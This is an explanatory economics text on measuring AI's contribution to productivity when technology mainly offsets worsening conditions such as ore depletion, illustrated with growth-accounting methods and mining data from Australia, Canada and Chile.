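# Measuring AI's economic contribution when it mostly offsets worsening conditions

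## Output, productivity and the meaning of an offsetting gain

An offsetting gain is the part of a technology's economic effect that cancels the effect of worsening conditions, meaning changes such as depletion, ageing or harder research that raise the inputs needed for the same output. If better drilling software cuts a mine's costs by as much as poorer ore raises them, costs stay the same and the software's contribution does not appear as growth. Resource economists have long used a version of this idea. Cuddington and Nülle (2014), in *Variable long-term trends in mineral prices*, describe a "tug of war" between exploration, depletion and technological change. The idea matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because people commonly judge AI's economic effect by whether growth has sped up. If it has not, AI may have done little so far, or it may have done a good deal to offset worsening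 conditions. The second explanation is hard to check without measuring those conditions separately.

### Output and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, in its glossary entry *Gross domestic product (GDP)*, also calls it value added, meaning what industry and government produce minus the goods and services they use up in production. The steel in a car therefore counts once, as part of the car. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation, so a change in it is a change in quantities. GDP per head is GDP divided by the population.

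Labour productivity is output per hour worked. GDP per head equals output per hour times hours worked per person, so when many people in a country retire, GDP per head can fall even if everyone still at work produces as much per hour as before.

Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with all measured inputs combined. Australian statisticians and the OECD call it multifactor productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics explainer *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* uses the example of three imaginary firms that dig trenches. Alice employs ten people who dig a mile a day by hand. Bob digs the same mile with two people and an excavator, so his labour productivity is five times hers. But the excavator costs as much as eight workers, and the two firms therefore have the same combined inputs and the same TFP. Carlos also has two people and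 an excavator, but digs a mile and a half a day. His TFP is 50 per cent higher than theirs, perhaps because he schedules the work or trains his operators better.

Now suppose that Carlos's next job is in rocky ground, where Bob's crew would dig only two thirds of a mile a day and Carlos digs a mile. Anyone who counts only workers, excavators and miles will conclude that Carlos is as productive as Bob was in soft soil. Carlos's methods still increase output by 50 per cent, but that gain only offsets the effect of the rock.

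Rock can do this because nobody measures TFP directly. Statisticians subtract the contributions of measured inputs from output growth and call the remainder TFP growth, a procedure known as growth accounting. *Office of Productivity and Technology*, part of the BLS handbook of methods, lists technological change, economies of scale, the reallocation of resources and better management among the sources of that remainder. The remainder also includes changes in unmeasured inputs. Topp and Kulys (2013), of Australia's Productivity Commission, give rainfall as the most straightforward case in *On productivity*. Australian statisticians do not count rain as an input to farming, so a drought lowers farming's recorded TFP even though the farmers are as competent as the year before.

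AI can also raise labour productivity without changing TFP. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, a primer for the research organisation RAND, divides growth in output per hour into contributions from a better-skilled workforce, more capital per worker, and TFP. A firm that buys a lot of computing equipment may get more from each hour of work just because each worker has more equipment.

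### Levels and growth rates

A level is an amount at a given date, and a growth rate is the percentage by which the level changes in a year. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, plots US income per person over 150 years on a scale where equal distances are equal percentage changes. The plot is close to a straight line, which means that the growth rate stayed at about 2 per cent a year. Over 150 years, that rate multiplies the level by nearly twenty.

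A one-off improvement permanently raises the level of output, but it raises the growth rate only while it is taking effect. Timothy Taylor, in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP ends up 19 per cent higher. If that gain is spread over twenty years, it adds about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth during that period and nothing afterwards.

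An input can play a part in production and still show a zero in a table of growth contributions. OECD's *Environmentally Adjusted Multifactor Productivity* warns that a zero contribution from natural resources means a country's use of them was stable, though that use may still be large.

### The offset identity

The relation between an offsetting gain and recorded growth fits on one line:

*observed growth = growth from AI + growth from everything else − loss from worsening conditions*

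Each term is in percentage points a year, and the sum is very nearly exact when the rates are small. If AI adds 1 point, everything else adds 1.5, and worsening conditions take away 1, observed growth is 1.5 per cent. One could say that AI cancelled the worsening and everything else produced the growth, or that everything else cancelled the worsening and AI supplied most of the remaining growth. These descriptions differ only in wording. Without AI, growth would be 0.5 per cent in both, so AI's contribution is 1 point.

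Subtracting AI's contribution from a total does not show what would have happened without AI, because firms would have bought other machines or shut their most expensive sites. The proper comparison is with a no-AI path, the estimated course of output or costs if nobody had used AI and everything else had adjusted. Conditions also respond to prices and costs. Topp and Kulys point out that when mineral prices are high, miners find it profitable to work poorer deposits, which lowers recorded TFP. If AI makes extraction cheaper, it could have the same effect and so cause some of the worsening that it offsets.

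In a hypothetical sector, worsening conditions alone would raise the cost of a unit of output by 3 per cent a year. AI holds that cost flat by cutting it 2.9 per cent every year. Wages and other input prices are constant and nothing else changes, so unit cost varies in inverse proportion to TFP.

| Year | Unit cost without AI | Cumulative cut due to AI | Recorded unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 100 |
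| 1 | 103 | 2.9% | 100 |
| 5 | 116 | 13.7% | 100 |
| 10 | 134 | 25.6% | 100 |

Recorded productivity growth is zero for ten years. Yet without AI, the unit cost would be 34 per cent higher (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.344), and the sector would need about a third more labour, machinery and materials to produce the same output.

AI has to improve every year to offset conditions that keep worsening. A single AI tool that cut costs by 10 per cent and then stopped improving would offset the same worsening for about three and a half years, after which unit cost would pass its starting level and keep rising. If conditions stopped worsening while AI went on improving at its old pace, recorded productivity growth would jump from zero to 3 per cent a year, and an observer might mistake this for a breakthrough in AI.

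Australian mining has come close to this pattern. In *Productivity in the Mining Industry*, Topp, Soames and colleagues (2008) report that the industry's recorded TFP grew by 0.01 per cent a year between 1974–75 and 2006–07, and estimate that it would have grown by 2.3 per cent a year without the observed depletion of deposits. At that rate, TFP would have roughly doubled over the 32 years. They attribute the offset to technology and better management, particularly the spread of open-cut mining and of larger, more automated equipment. The case is good evidence that offsets of this size occur, but not that AI produces them, because the period ended long before today's AI.

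### Mismeasured output and misattributed growth

When a technology such as AI has no visible effect on economic statistics, people tend to conflate the complaint that statisticians measure GDP wrongly with the complaint that GDP growth, even if measured perfectly, is a poor measure of what the technology contributed.

Sytsma gives the usual reasons for thinking the output figures are wrong. Search engines and chatbots are often free to the user, so GDP largely omits their value. If price indexes miss improvements in quality, they overstate inflation and understate real output. And when a company builds its own AI model, redesigns its business around it and retrains its staff, national accountants treat much of the spending as a running cost, although it is an investment. Measured productivity is then too low in the early years of adoption and recovers later, a pattern economists call the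 productivity J-curve. In all of these cases, better accounting would fix the problem, because people received or built something of value that the accounts left out.

In the ten-year example, the sector makes the same quantity from the same inputs in year ten as in year zero, so a statistician who records no growth is right. Topp and Kulys make a similar point about mining, where a fall in recorded TFP caused by poorer deposits reflects a real increase in production costs, not technical regress. They add that adjusting TFP for resource quality makes it a better indicator of technical progress, but the adjusted figure no longer tracks the purchased inputs that each unit of output requires. The unadjusted figure is therefore the right one for judging whether a country is getting richer, but not for judging what the technology did.

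AI can contribute to GDP even when growth is zero. Without AI, the sector would have to draw extra workers and machines from other uses or produce less, and GDP would be lower. The level of GDP therefore already includes AI's contribution, but that contribution can't be identified from the growth rate.

Both complaints may be true of the same economy, but evidence for one does not support the other. OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026) cites online experiments in which researchers asked Americans how much money they would accept to give up AI services, and inferred large and rising benefits. That is a reason to suspect that GDP misses something consumers value, but it doesn't show whether AI is holding down the cost of copper.

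### Kinds of worsening, and the main objection

Depletion raises costs because miners and drillers take the richest and most accessible deposits first, so later output takes more effort per tonne or barrel. Ageing shrinks the share of the population that works, so GDP per head falls unless each hour of work yields more. As problems get harder and systems more complex, making a discovery or maintaining a system takes more work than it used to.

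Jones applies the idea of rising difficulty to AI. Electricity, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during the 150 years of 2 per cent growth, and none of them raised the rate. He thinks this is partly because ideas are getting harder to find, so the economy needs major new ideas just to keep growing at the same rate. AI may be the latest of these, and without it growth would slow. Jones calls this the pessimistic view, and is more inclined to think that AI will change things profoundly over 25 years.

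The straight line on Jones's chart would look the same even if no single technology had much influence on the growth rate. His own theory offers another possible explanation, which is that long-run growth in income per person depends on growth in the number of people looking for ideas. If steady growth proved that a technology had prevented a decline, it would prove the same of every invention of the past 150 years. This is the main objection to the idea of offsetting gains, and the identity makes it precise. Observed growth is known, but AI's contribution and the loss from worsening conditions are not, and adding five percentage points to both leaves observed growth the same.

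The worsening must therefore be measured independently of the productivity figures it is supposed to explain. For mining, Topp and colleagues built such an index from ore grades, the ratio of saleable to raw coal, and the flow rates of oil and gas fields. Even so, estimates differ widely. Topp and Kulys compare that study, whose result they give as 2.5 per cent a year rather than 2.3, with another of the same industry over the same years, whose result was 1.15 per cent. They found no estimates of the change in environmental inputs for water and electricity supply.

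Improvements in conditions have to be counted too, because an analyst who counts only worsening ones will find an offsetting gain almost anywhere. A rich new deposit or a run of wet years raises recorded productivity without any improvement in technology, and TFP growth then overstates technical progress, as Topp and Kulys note.

Measuring how much conditions have worsened does not identify what offset the worsening. In the Australian mines it was mostly bigger machines and open pits. For AI, the OECD finds no more than "early, tentative signals" in recent productivity figures, and TFP growth across its member countries was still weak in 2024. If conditions in a sector have measurably worsened and costs have held steady, AI may have produced an offsetting gain, provided someone can show that it was in use there and cut costs. AI has probably done little so far in a sector where conditions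 have not changed and productivity is flat.

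## Growth accounting when an input is getting worse

A productivity calculation can treat an ore body or a year's rainfall as an input, with a quantity and a weight, just as it treats labour and machines. Choosing the quantity and the weight is harder than doing the arithmetic, and total factor productivity (TFP) for the same mine can fall under one defensible choice and rise under another.

### The standard calculation

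Growth accounting starts from a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs. Topp and Kulys set out the one behind the Australian statistics:

*Y = A × f(K, L, I)*

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and I stands for intermediate inputs, the energy, materials and services that an industry buys from others. A is TFP, whose growth statisticians calculate as a remainder:

*TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth + labour's share × labour growth + intermediate inputs' share × their growth)*

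Each input's weight is its share of total cost, and the shares add up to one. Cost shares serve as weights because a firm that keeps its costs down hires labour until the last hour adds no more to revenue than it costs. If wages make up 30 per cent of costs, 1 per cent more labour should raise output by about 0.3 per cent. This reasoning assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output.

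Suppose an industry's output grows 3 per cent in a year. Its capital grows 4 per cent, its labour 1 per cent and its intermediate inputs 2 per cent, with shares of 30, 30 and 40 per cent. Combined inputs grow by 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 2.3 per cent, so TFP growth is 0.7 per cent.

Many published figures use value added, which is output minus intermediate inputs, and count only capital and labour as inputs. In the same industry, value added grows 3.7 per cent and capital and labour together grow 2.5 per cent, so TFP growth is 1.2 per cent. The technology is the same in both calculations, but the gain is larger relative to value added than to total output, so anyone comparing two productivity studies has to check which measure each one uses.

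### Adding a natural resource

For industries that depend heavily on nature, Topp and Kulys add a resource input, R:

*Y = A × f(K, L, I, R)*

The growth calculation then subtracts one more term, the resource's share multiplied by the resource's growth. The shares must still add up to one, so the other inputs' shares become smaller.

Suppose that output, capital and labour each grow 1 per cent a year, ignoring intermediate inputs. Combined inputs grow 1 per cent whatever their shares, so measured TFP growth is zero. Now suppose that production also uses a resource that makes up 30 per cent of total cost and shrinks 5 per cent a year. Combined input growth becomes 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−5) = −0.8 per cent. Output still grows 1 per cent, so TFP growth is 1.8 per cent. After ten years at that rate, the same inputs would yield about a fifth more output, a gain that the standard calculation would not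 show.

Brandt, Schreyer and Zipperer (2013), in *Productivity measurement with natural capital*, an OECD working paper, derive a shortcut for the correction:

*correction to TFP growth = resource's cost share × (growth of other inputs − growth of the resource input)*

In the example this is 0.3 × (1 + 5) = 1.8 points. Omitting a resource causes a bias even when the resource is growing, if it grows more slowly than the other inputs. If it grows at the same pace, omitting it causes no bias, however important it is. If its share is tiny, even a collapse causes little bias. Belgium's extraction of fuels and minerals fell by 20 per cent a year in the OECD data, yet the correction to Belgian TFP growth was zero to two decimal places.

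The resource input can also shrink because a government restricts its use. Topp and Kulys count a dam site as an input to the water supply, and the atmosphere as an input to coal-fired electricity because power stations release waste into it. Australian cities stopped building dams and turned to desalination plants, partly because voters opposed new dams. Water companies then needed more capital and labour per litre, so their recorded TFP fell. Topp and Kulys expect this drag on TFP growth to fade once the new plants supply most of the water. TFP would then rise or fall with the efficiency of desalination, but from a lower level.

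### Choosing a quantity and a weight

Markets supply a price for labour and machinery but seldom for the ore that a mine uses up. Analysts have several ways round this.

The most direct correction is to adjust output for resource yield, the amount of saleable product per unit of material extracted. Topp, Soames and colleagues built a yield index for Australian mining. Applying such an index one for one adds three points to TFP growth when yield falls 3 per cent. This is about right for digging, hauling and crushing, where costs depend on tonnes of rock, but too much for smelting and shipping, where they depend on tonnes of metal.

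Brandt and colleagues use resource rents instead. A resource rent is the revenue left after a company has paid all its extraction costs, including a normal return on its machinery. Brandt and colleagues treat the rent as the cost of the resource, which determines its weight, and measure its quantity by the amount extracted. In principle, the rent should be calculated from the cost of extracting the last tonne. The World Bank data they use give only the average cost, which is usually lower, so the rents are probably too high.

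A related method weights the resource by its user cost, meaning what it costs the owner to hold and use an asset for a year. Hoang (2017), in *Accounting for Natural Capital in Mining MFP*, compares the two for Australia. For an ore body the formula is:

*user cost = opening value × [interest rate − expected price rise + (1 + expected price rise) × share of the stock extracted]*

Suppose the ore body is worth $100 million, the interest rate is 5 per cent, the owner expects the price of ore in the ground to rise 3 per cent, and the mine extracts 4 per cent of the stock. The user cost is then 100 × (0.05 − 0.03 + 1.03 × 0.04), or about $6.1 million. If the owner instead expects a 10 per cent price rise, the user cost is minus $0.6 million, and the resource has a negative weight. Hoang points out that user cost equals resource rent if everything turns out as the owner expected at the start of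 the year, which he considers extremely unlikely. User cost avoids that assumption, but the analyst has to guess what owners expected, and the guess can strongly affect the result.

Energy use can stand in for resource quality where nobody has recorded ore grades. Poorer ore means more rock to move and grind for each tonne of metal, so rising energy use per tonne suggests the ore is getting worse. But more efficient trucks and mills reduce energy use, so the proxy understates the worsening in the mines where technology has saved the most energy, which is a serious problem when the aim is to find an offsetting gain. Replacing workers with machines raises energy use even if the ore is as good as before, so it makes the proxy overstate the worsening.

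An estimated cost function lets the data settle how much quality matters. In a simple version,

*ln C = a + b ln Y + c ln W − g ln Q − m t*

where C is total cost, Y output, W the prices of purchased inputs, Q the quality of the resource and t the year. The coefficient g is the percentage by which costs rise when quality falls 1 per cent, and m is the yearly rate of technical progress. Obst (2024), in *Using Ecosystem Accounting to Integrate the Environment in Measures of Multifactor Productivity*, describes a proposal by Schreyer along these lines, in which costs depend on the services that ecosystems provide and nobody has to give nature a share of income. The difficulty is statistical. If ore grades decline smoothly and technology improves smoothly, a regression on one national industry can't tell the two trends apart. It needs many mines whose grades have changed at different rates.

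A hypothetical mine shows how much the choice matters. Its metal output is constant while its purchased inputs grow 1 per cent a year. The ore grade falls 3 per cent a year, so the mine digs 3 per cent more ore each year. Rents make up 20 per cent of total cost, and energy use per tonne of metal rises 2 per cent a year.

| Treatment of the ore | TFP growth, per cent a year |
|---|---|
| Left out | −1.0 |
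| Weighted by rent, counted in tonnes of ore | −1.4 |
| Weighted by rent, counted in tonnes of metal | −0.8 |
| Rise in energy per tonne of metal added back | +1.0 |
| Cost function with g = 0.7 | +1.1 |
| Fall in resource yield added back one for one | +2.0 |

The rent method gives low figures because it treats poorer ore as a smaller quantity of ore. A mine that is short of ore can partly make up for it with better recovery and more careful digging, so a weight of 20 per cent may be reasonable. But when the grade falls, every truckload contains less metal, which lowers the productivity of all the mine's equipment, and a weight equal to the rent share is much too small. The one-for-one method gives too large a weight if a large part of the mine's costs doesn't depend on tonnes of rock.

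User cost is not in the table because it changes only the weight. If user cost were 6 per cent of total cost instead of 20, the correction for ore counted in metal would fall from 0.2 points to 0.06.

Differences of this kind probably explain some of the gap between the Australian mining estimates of 1.15 and 2.5 per cent a year. Topp and Kulys note that the studies used different approaches but all found a strong downward bias in the official figures. The direction of the bias is therefore much better established than its size.

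### Corrections in both directions

Brandt and colleagues applied the rent method to 25 countries between 1985 and 2008, counting oil, gas, coal and about ten minerals. The correction was downward for Australia, Denmark, Finland, New Zealand and Norway, so resource use did not always lag behind other inputs.

| Country | Growth of resource extraction | Growth of labour and capital | Standard TFP growth | Corrected TFP growth |
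|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 4.97 | 1.46 | 1.18 | 1.02 |
| Australia | 4.14 | 2.41 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Canada | 1.51 | 2.26 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| United States | −0.99 | 1.84 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| United Kingdom | −1.20 | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.33 |

Norway's oil output grew much faster than its labour and capital, so the standard method counted some of the growth from pumping more oil as growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Extraction fell in Britain and the United States, so the standard method slightly understated their TFP growth.

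Norway's correction was downward until about 2000. Then oil extraction began to decline and the correction turned upward, just as high oil prices were increasing the resource's share of costs. The later upward corrections cancelled much of the earlier downward ones, so the average is only −0.16 points. Multiplying Norway's average rent share of 17 per cent by the gap between the average growth rates would give about −0.6.

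The correction can raise estimated TFP growth even during a resource boom. It did so for Canada, Chile, Mexico, Russia and South Africa, because investment grew faster than extraction. Russia's estimate rose from 2.21 to 2.50 per cent.

The correction's dependence on prices is open to criticism. Brandt and colleagues defend it by arguing that an input deserves more weight when it becomes more expensive, as labour would. That is sound for explaining income growth but less suitable for detecting technical progress. When the price of copper halves, rents may almost disappear, and so may the correction, even though the ore is as poor as it was the year before.

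For whole economies the corrections are small. Resources rarely contributed as much as a quarter of a percentage point to growth, and in the United States the correction was 0.02 points. Average TFP growth in the 21 countries with data fell from about 1.5 per cent a year in 2000–07 to about −0.3 per cent in 2023–24 (OECD 2026). The kind of mineral depletion Brandt and colleagues measured could account for very little of that fall. Their method misses most of the effect of declining grades, but the extractive industries are also a small part of most rich economies. If worsening conditions are hiding a large contribution from AI in national statistics, most of the worsening must be happening outside mines and oil fields.

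The OECD has since widened the calculation, which it now calls environmentally adjusted multifactor productivity. The latest version covers 49 countries from 1996 to 2018, with 25 natural inputs that include cropland, fisheries and timber. It also treats 12 greenhouse gases and air pollutants as undesirable outputs. A power station that installs filters uses more inputs to produce the same electricity, so its standard TFP falls, but the adjusted calculation counts the cleaner air as extra output. OECD economists found that emissions fell in 33 of the 49 countries, which made pollution-adjusted growth higher than GDP growth there.

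Pollution has no market price, so the OECD infers one from a regression of output on emissions. It also uses a simpler measure of capital than in its standard productivity figures, and warns that environmental factors therefore don't explain the whole gap between the two series. Obst warns that if smoke from a factory raises the maintenance costs of nearby buildings, GDP is already lower, and deducting the smoke from the factory's output may count some of the harm twice. Much of the benefit of the coastal flood protection that mangroves provide lies outside GDP, so a calculation that counts the mangroves as an input but not the protection as an output understates productivity. The series stops in 2018, so it doesn't cover the recent years of AI adoption.

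### Canadian oil and gas

Corrections are larger within a single extractive industry. *Accounting for Natural Capital in Productivity of the Mining and Oil and Gas Sector* (Adams and Wang, 2015), a Statistics Canada study, applies the rent method to Canadian oil and gas extraction from 1981 to 2009. It calculates the rent by assuming that machinery and wells earn the same long-run return as capital in other Canadian businesses, and attributing any surplus to the oil and gas in the ground.

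Over the whole period, TFP in the industry fell 2.2 per cent a year by the standard measure and 1.5 per cent a year when oil and gas reserves were included as an input. The industry's value added grew 2.3 per cent a year, and growing extraction contributed about 0.3 points of that.

Most of the correction comes from the later years. Between 1981 and 2000, extraction and produced capital (wells, machinery and other investment) grew at similar rates, 3.2 and 3.6 per cent a year, and the correction raised TFP growth only from just below zero to 0.3 per cent. From 2000 to 2008, produced capital grew 7.2 per cent a year while extraction grew 0.8 per cent, and rising prices brought the resource's share of costs to about a quarter. The shortcut formula gives a correction of roughly 0.255 × (7.2 − 0.8) = 1.6 percentage points. Adams and Wang's full calculation gives 1.7, which raises TFP growth from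 −7.0 to −5.3 per cent a year.

So the resource did not have to shrink. Canada extracted almost twice as much in 2009 as in 1981, but its stock of wells and equipment grew even faster.

Adams and Wang state that their method does not adjust for the quality of the resource, so a fall of 5.3 per cent a year is not evidence that Canadian oil producers became less capable. Over the period, Canada's output of crude oil hardly grew, while its output of bitumen, a heavy oil that companies mine or heat with steam to make it flow, grew 8.4 per cent a year. The method weights each fuel by its rent, but it makes no allowance for wells or bitumen deposits that become harder to work over time. Part of the remaining decline could therefore be unmeasured worsening, and part may be due to timing, since companies spend heavily on projects years before they produce any oil. Hoang makes the same point about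 Australian mining. Adding natural resources as an input turned a fall in TFP since 2003–04 into small growth in most years, but delays between investment and output probably contributed to the original fall.

Attributing all of the remaining Canadian decline to poorer deposits and concluding that technology was improving all along would require a separate measure of how much harder each barrel became to extract.

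### Technology or cost

Correcting TFP for the resource makes it a better guide to technology but, as Topp and Kulys point out, a worse one to costs. In the hypothetical mine, purchased inputs per tonne of metal rise 1 per cent a year. A copper buyer or a finance ministry needs that figure, and uncorrected TFP growth of −1.0 per cent captures it exactly. The yield method's +2.0 per cent estimates how fast the mine's methods improved. Anyone who used it to forecast costs would expect copper to get cheaper while it was becoming more expensive, so it makes sense to publish both numbers.

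The corrected figure also doesn't isolate AI's contribution, because it includes every other improvement in the mine's methods and may omit some of AI's effects. If a company buys AI systems as an investment, growth accounting counts their normal return under capital, and only the benefit beyond that return appears in TFP. More of AI's contribution will be counted under capital as countries adopt the 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts (SNA), the international standard for compiling GDP, because the revision lists AI and data among the new assets.

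### Depletion as a charge against income

National accountants use "depletion" to mean the using up of reserves, whether or not extraction is getting harder. An oil country that pumps and sells its reserves is partly running down its wealth, but GDP counts the income from the oil as value added and deducts nothing for the reserves used up. A country can quickly use up a shallow, easily drilled field without any rise in costs, while extraction costs can rise steeply in a country with enough poor ore to last for centuries.

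Under the 2008 edition of the System of National Accounts (SNA), statisticians recorded depletion only as a change in the balance sheet, so it did not reduce any measure of income. The new edition, which the UN Statistical Commission adopted in March 2025, treats depletion as a cost of production, like the wear and tear of machinery. The UN Statistics Division's *Consistency with the 2025 SNA update issues* (2026) calls this one of the edition's most significant changes. The draft text of the *System of National Accounts 2025* (2024) explains that value added should represent the value that production creates, so it "ought to be measured net" of both costs.

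Depletion is deducted in calculating net domestic product, not GDP. ISWGNA (2024), the inter-agency working group that oversees the standard, uses the term "net domestic product" only for GDP minus both depreciation and depletion. The OECD's *Measuring natural resources*, a chapter of its guide for statisticians, reports that growth in net domestic product is now the "conceptually preferred measure of economic growth", for use alongside GDP growth. TFP figures that start from GDP do not change, because deducting depletion from income does not add a resource as an input.

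A worked example in the OECD's *Volume measures, time series, quarterly estimates and recording natural resources*, another chapter of the guide, shows what the charge consists of. The value of a country's subsoil assets falls from 204 to 200 over the year, even though a rise in resource prices added 11.3. At constant prices it falls to 189, because depletion of 20.9 exceeds new discoveries and upward reappraisals of about 6. Only the depletion reduces net domestic product, while the discoveries and reappraisals are recorded directly on the balance sheet.

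Such a depletion charge is a poor guide to worsening conditions. The new definition of depletion refers to a decrease in the quantity of the stock. A proposal to let depletion also cover changes in quality is still under discussion, for the separate standard on environmental accounts. The OECD's method also values each tonne extracted at the average value of a tonne in the ground, so the charge understates the value used up when a mine takes its best ore first.

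Statistical offices will take some years to catch up. The OECD expects them to publish growth in net domestic product, but few have experience valuing resources at constant prices, and quarterly data on physical stocks are mostly lacking. The IMF's *Recent updates to the SNA and BPM* (2026) presents experimental estimates that use the extractive industry's entire net operating surplus as a stand-in for depletion. This is easy to calculate, but it attributes all of the industry's profit to the resource, including the return on machinery.

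The same oil field can therefore distort GDP and TFP growth in opposite directions. Suppose depletion makes up 10 of a country's GDP of 100, and its drilling methods improve 2 per cent a year while its wells deteriorate at the same rate. GDP then overstates the income the country could sustain, and TFP growth of zero understates its technical progress.

How the accounts treat an AI system in such a country depends on what the system does. If it lets operators pump 10 per cent more oil from the same field at no extra cost, GDP rises, but depletion also rises from 10 to 11, offsetting part of the gain in net income. If it makes previously unreachable oil recoverable, the extra reserves go on the balance sheet as a reappraisal. That year's GDP, net domestic product and TFP do not count these reserves, although they may keep production from falling ten years later.

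## Automation and falling ore grades in mining

Mining is a good place to look for offsetting gains because companies test the metal content of their ore as they dig, leaving a record of how it changed. Australian economists have used such records to argue that poorer deposits hid a large improvement in mining methods between the 1970s and the 2000s. Their estimates stop around 2010, before most of today's driverless trucks and AI systems arrived.

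### Why poorer ore costs more

Ore grade is the share of metal in the rock that a mine processes. A typical copper mine strips away waste rock, digs out the ore, grinds it to powder and separates the copper minerals into a concentrate for the smelter. The rest of the powder becomes tailings, a slurry that the mine has to store permanently.

In the hypothetical mine below, the plant recovers 90 per cent of the copper in the ore and produces a concentrate that is 25 per cent copper by weight. The mine removes two tonnes of waste rock for each tonne of ore, and grinding uses 15 kilowatt-hours per tonne of ore.

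| For each tonne of copper | Grade 1.0% | Grade 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ore processed, tonnes | 111 | 222 |
| Ore and waste rock moved, tonnes | 333 | 667 |
| Electricity for grinding, kWh | 1,670 | 3,330 |
| Tailings, tonnes | 107 | 218 |
| Concentrate sent to the smelter, tonnes | 4 | 4 |

Halving the ore grade doubles the digging, hauling and grinding needed per tonne of copper but leaves the amount of smelting unchanged. The same drop in grade also requires more additional ore when the grade is already low. A drop from 1.0 to 0.9 per cent requires 11 per cent more ore per tonne of copper, while a drop from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent requires 25 per cent more.

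A deposit can get worse while its grade holds steady, and an index built from grades alone misses this. As a pit deepens, trucks have further to climb. The mill has to grind finer-grained ore smaller before the minerals separate. Topp and colleagues give the example of Mount Isa in Queensland, where the lead and zinc plant performed much worse in the 1980s as its ore became finer-grained. They also note that Queensland's open-cut coal mines have had to remove more and more earth for each tonne of coal.

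### Three estimates for Australia

Topp and colleagues estimate that Australian mining's TFP would have grown by 2.3 per cent a year without the effects of depletion and construction delays, although their paper's summary mentions only depletion. Removing the effect of depletion alone gives 2.5 per cent.

Because mines take time to build, TFP falls during an investment boom and rises again when the new mines start producing. Topp and colleagues tracked 341 projects and found that construction took 2.1 years on average. To allow for the further time a mine needs to reach full output, they compared each year's output with the capital of three years earlier. Using a lag of two or four years instead changed the results little.

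To estimate the effect of depletion, they assume that companies would have used the same labour, machinery and materials if yields had not fallen. This is reasonable for a single year, since a mill costs about as much to run on poor rock as on rich rock, but it is less safe over three decades. They acknowledge that the method overstates the effect of depletion if falling yields led companies to use fewer inputs.

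Two later studies reached similar results by different methods. Syed, Grafton and colleagues (2015), in *Multifactor productivity growth and the Australian mining sector*, used energy consumption as a sign of resource quality and allowed for construction delays. Zheng and Bloch (2014), in *Australia's Mining Productivity Decline*, estimated how the industry's costs depend on natural resources, scale and capacity use, and treated the remaining change as technical progress.

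| Study | Period | Unadjusted TFP growth, % a year | Adjusted, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topp and colleagues | 1974–75 to 2006–07 | 0.01 | 2.3 |
| Syed and colleagues | 1985–86 to 2009–10 | −0.65 | 2.5 |
| Zheng and Bloch | 1974–75 to 2007–08 | −0.2 | 2.0 |

The agreement is encouraging, although the studies are not fully independent. All three start from official data on the same industry, and each of the later papers shares an author with the first. The studies also reach similar totals by making different corrections. Zheng and Bloch remove the effects of scale and capacity as well as those of poorer resources.

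It is less clear that technology produced the hidden growth. In a separate statistical test on Australian states for 1990–91 to 2009–10, Syed and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of technological change on TFP growth. They did find positive and significant effects of scale and of technical efficiency, meaning how close producers come to the best existing practice. With so few states, the test could easily have missed a real technological effect, but the result is still a reason not to attribute all the growth left over after the depletion adjustment to technology.

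Topp and colleagues recount that labour productivity at the Robe River iron ore mine in Western Australia rose sharply after managers abruptly changed working practices in 1986. New technology did help gold miners. In the 1980s they adopted carbon-in-pulp, a process that uses grains of carbon to collect dissolved gold from a slurry of ground ore, and this made much poorer ore worth processing. But a technique for extracting nickel with hot acid under high pressure, which attracted heavy investment around 2000, was an expensive failure.

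### What caused the fall after 2000

The mining industry's total factor productivity fell 24.3 per cent between 2000–01 and 2006–07. Topp and colleagues attribute about a third of the fall to construction delays, but the causes differed greatly between minerals.

| Contribution to the change in TFP, percentage points | Depletion | Construction delays | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
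| All mining | −24.2 | −8.1 | +8.0 | −24.3 |
| Oil and gas | −38.3 | −8.5 | +7.0 | −39.8 |
| Coal | −3.8 | −27.7 | +7.1 | −24.5 |
| Iron ore | not estimated | −34.7 | +6.0 | −28.7 |
| Copper | −78.4 | +13.0 | +50.1 | −15.4 |
| Gold | −1.7 | −1.7 | −23.1 | −26.5 |

Falling metal grades played a smaller part in the national decline than the headline result suggests. Oil and gas made up 31 per cent of the industry's value added in 2006–07, and more earlier in the decade, so declining oil fields probably account for at least half of the depletion effect. Delays explain more than the whole fall in coal and iron ore. Topp and colleagues made no depletion adjustment for iron ore, because the mines sell ore rather than metal and Australia's reserves are large and rich.

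The copper figures show how sensitive the method is. If falling grades took 78 points off copper's TFP in six years, other factors must have added 50 points, and it is hard to believe that better technology or management could have added that much. The copper data are erratic, partly because companies may have moved in and out of the survey. A one-for-one adjustment for grade probably also exaggerates the damage, which inflates the estimate of the hidden gain by the same amount.

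Depletion does not explain every fall in mining TFP. The average grade of Australian gold ore hardly changed after 1990–91, yet the TFP of gold mines declined.

### Copper in Chile

Ore grades and productivity both fell in Chile's mines, and most researchers have not found that the falling grades hid a large improvement. *Large Copper Mining Productivity in Chile* (2017), by the country's National Productivity Commission (CNEP), compares 2000 with 2014. Copper output rose 19 per cent, while energy use rose 79 per cent, labour 157 per cent and capital 178 per cent. By 2014, mines had to process 40 per cent more ore to produce the same amount of copper.

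Together, the higher output and lower grade imply about 67 per cent more ore, enough to explain most of the extra energy use. But labour per tonne of ore rose by about half, and capital per tonne by about two thirds.

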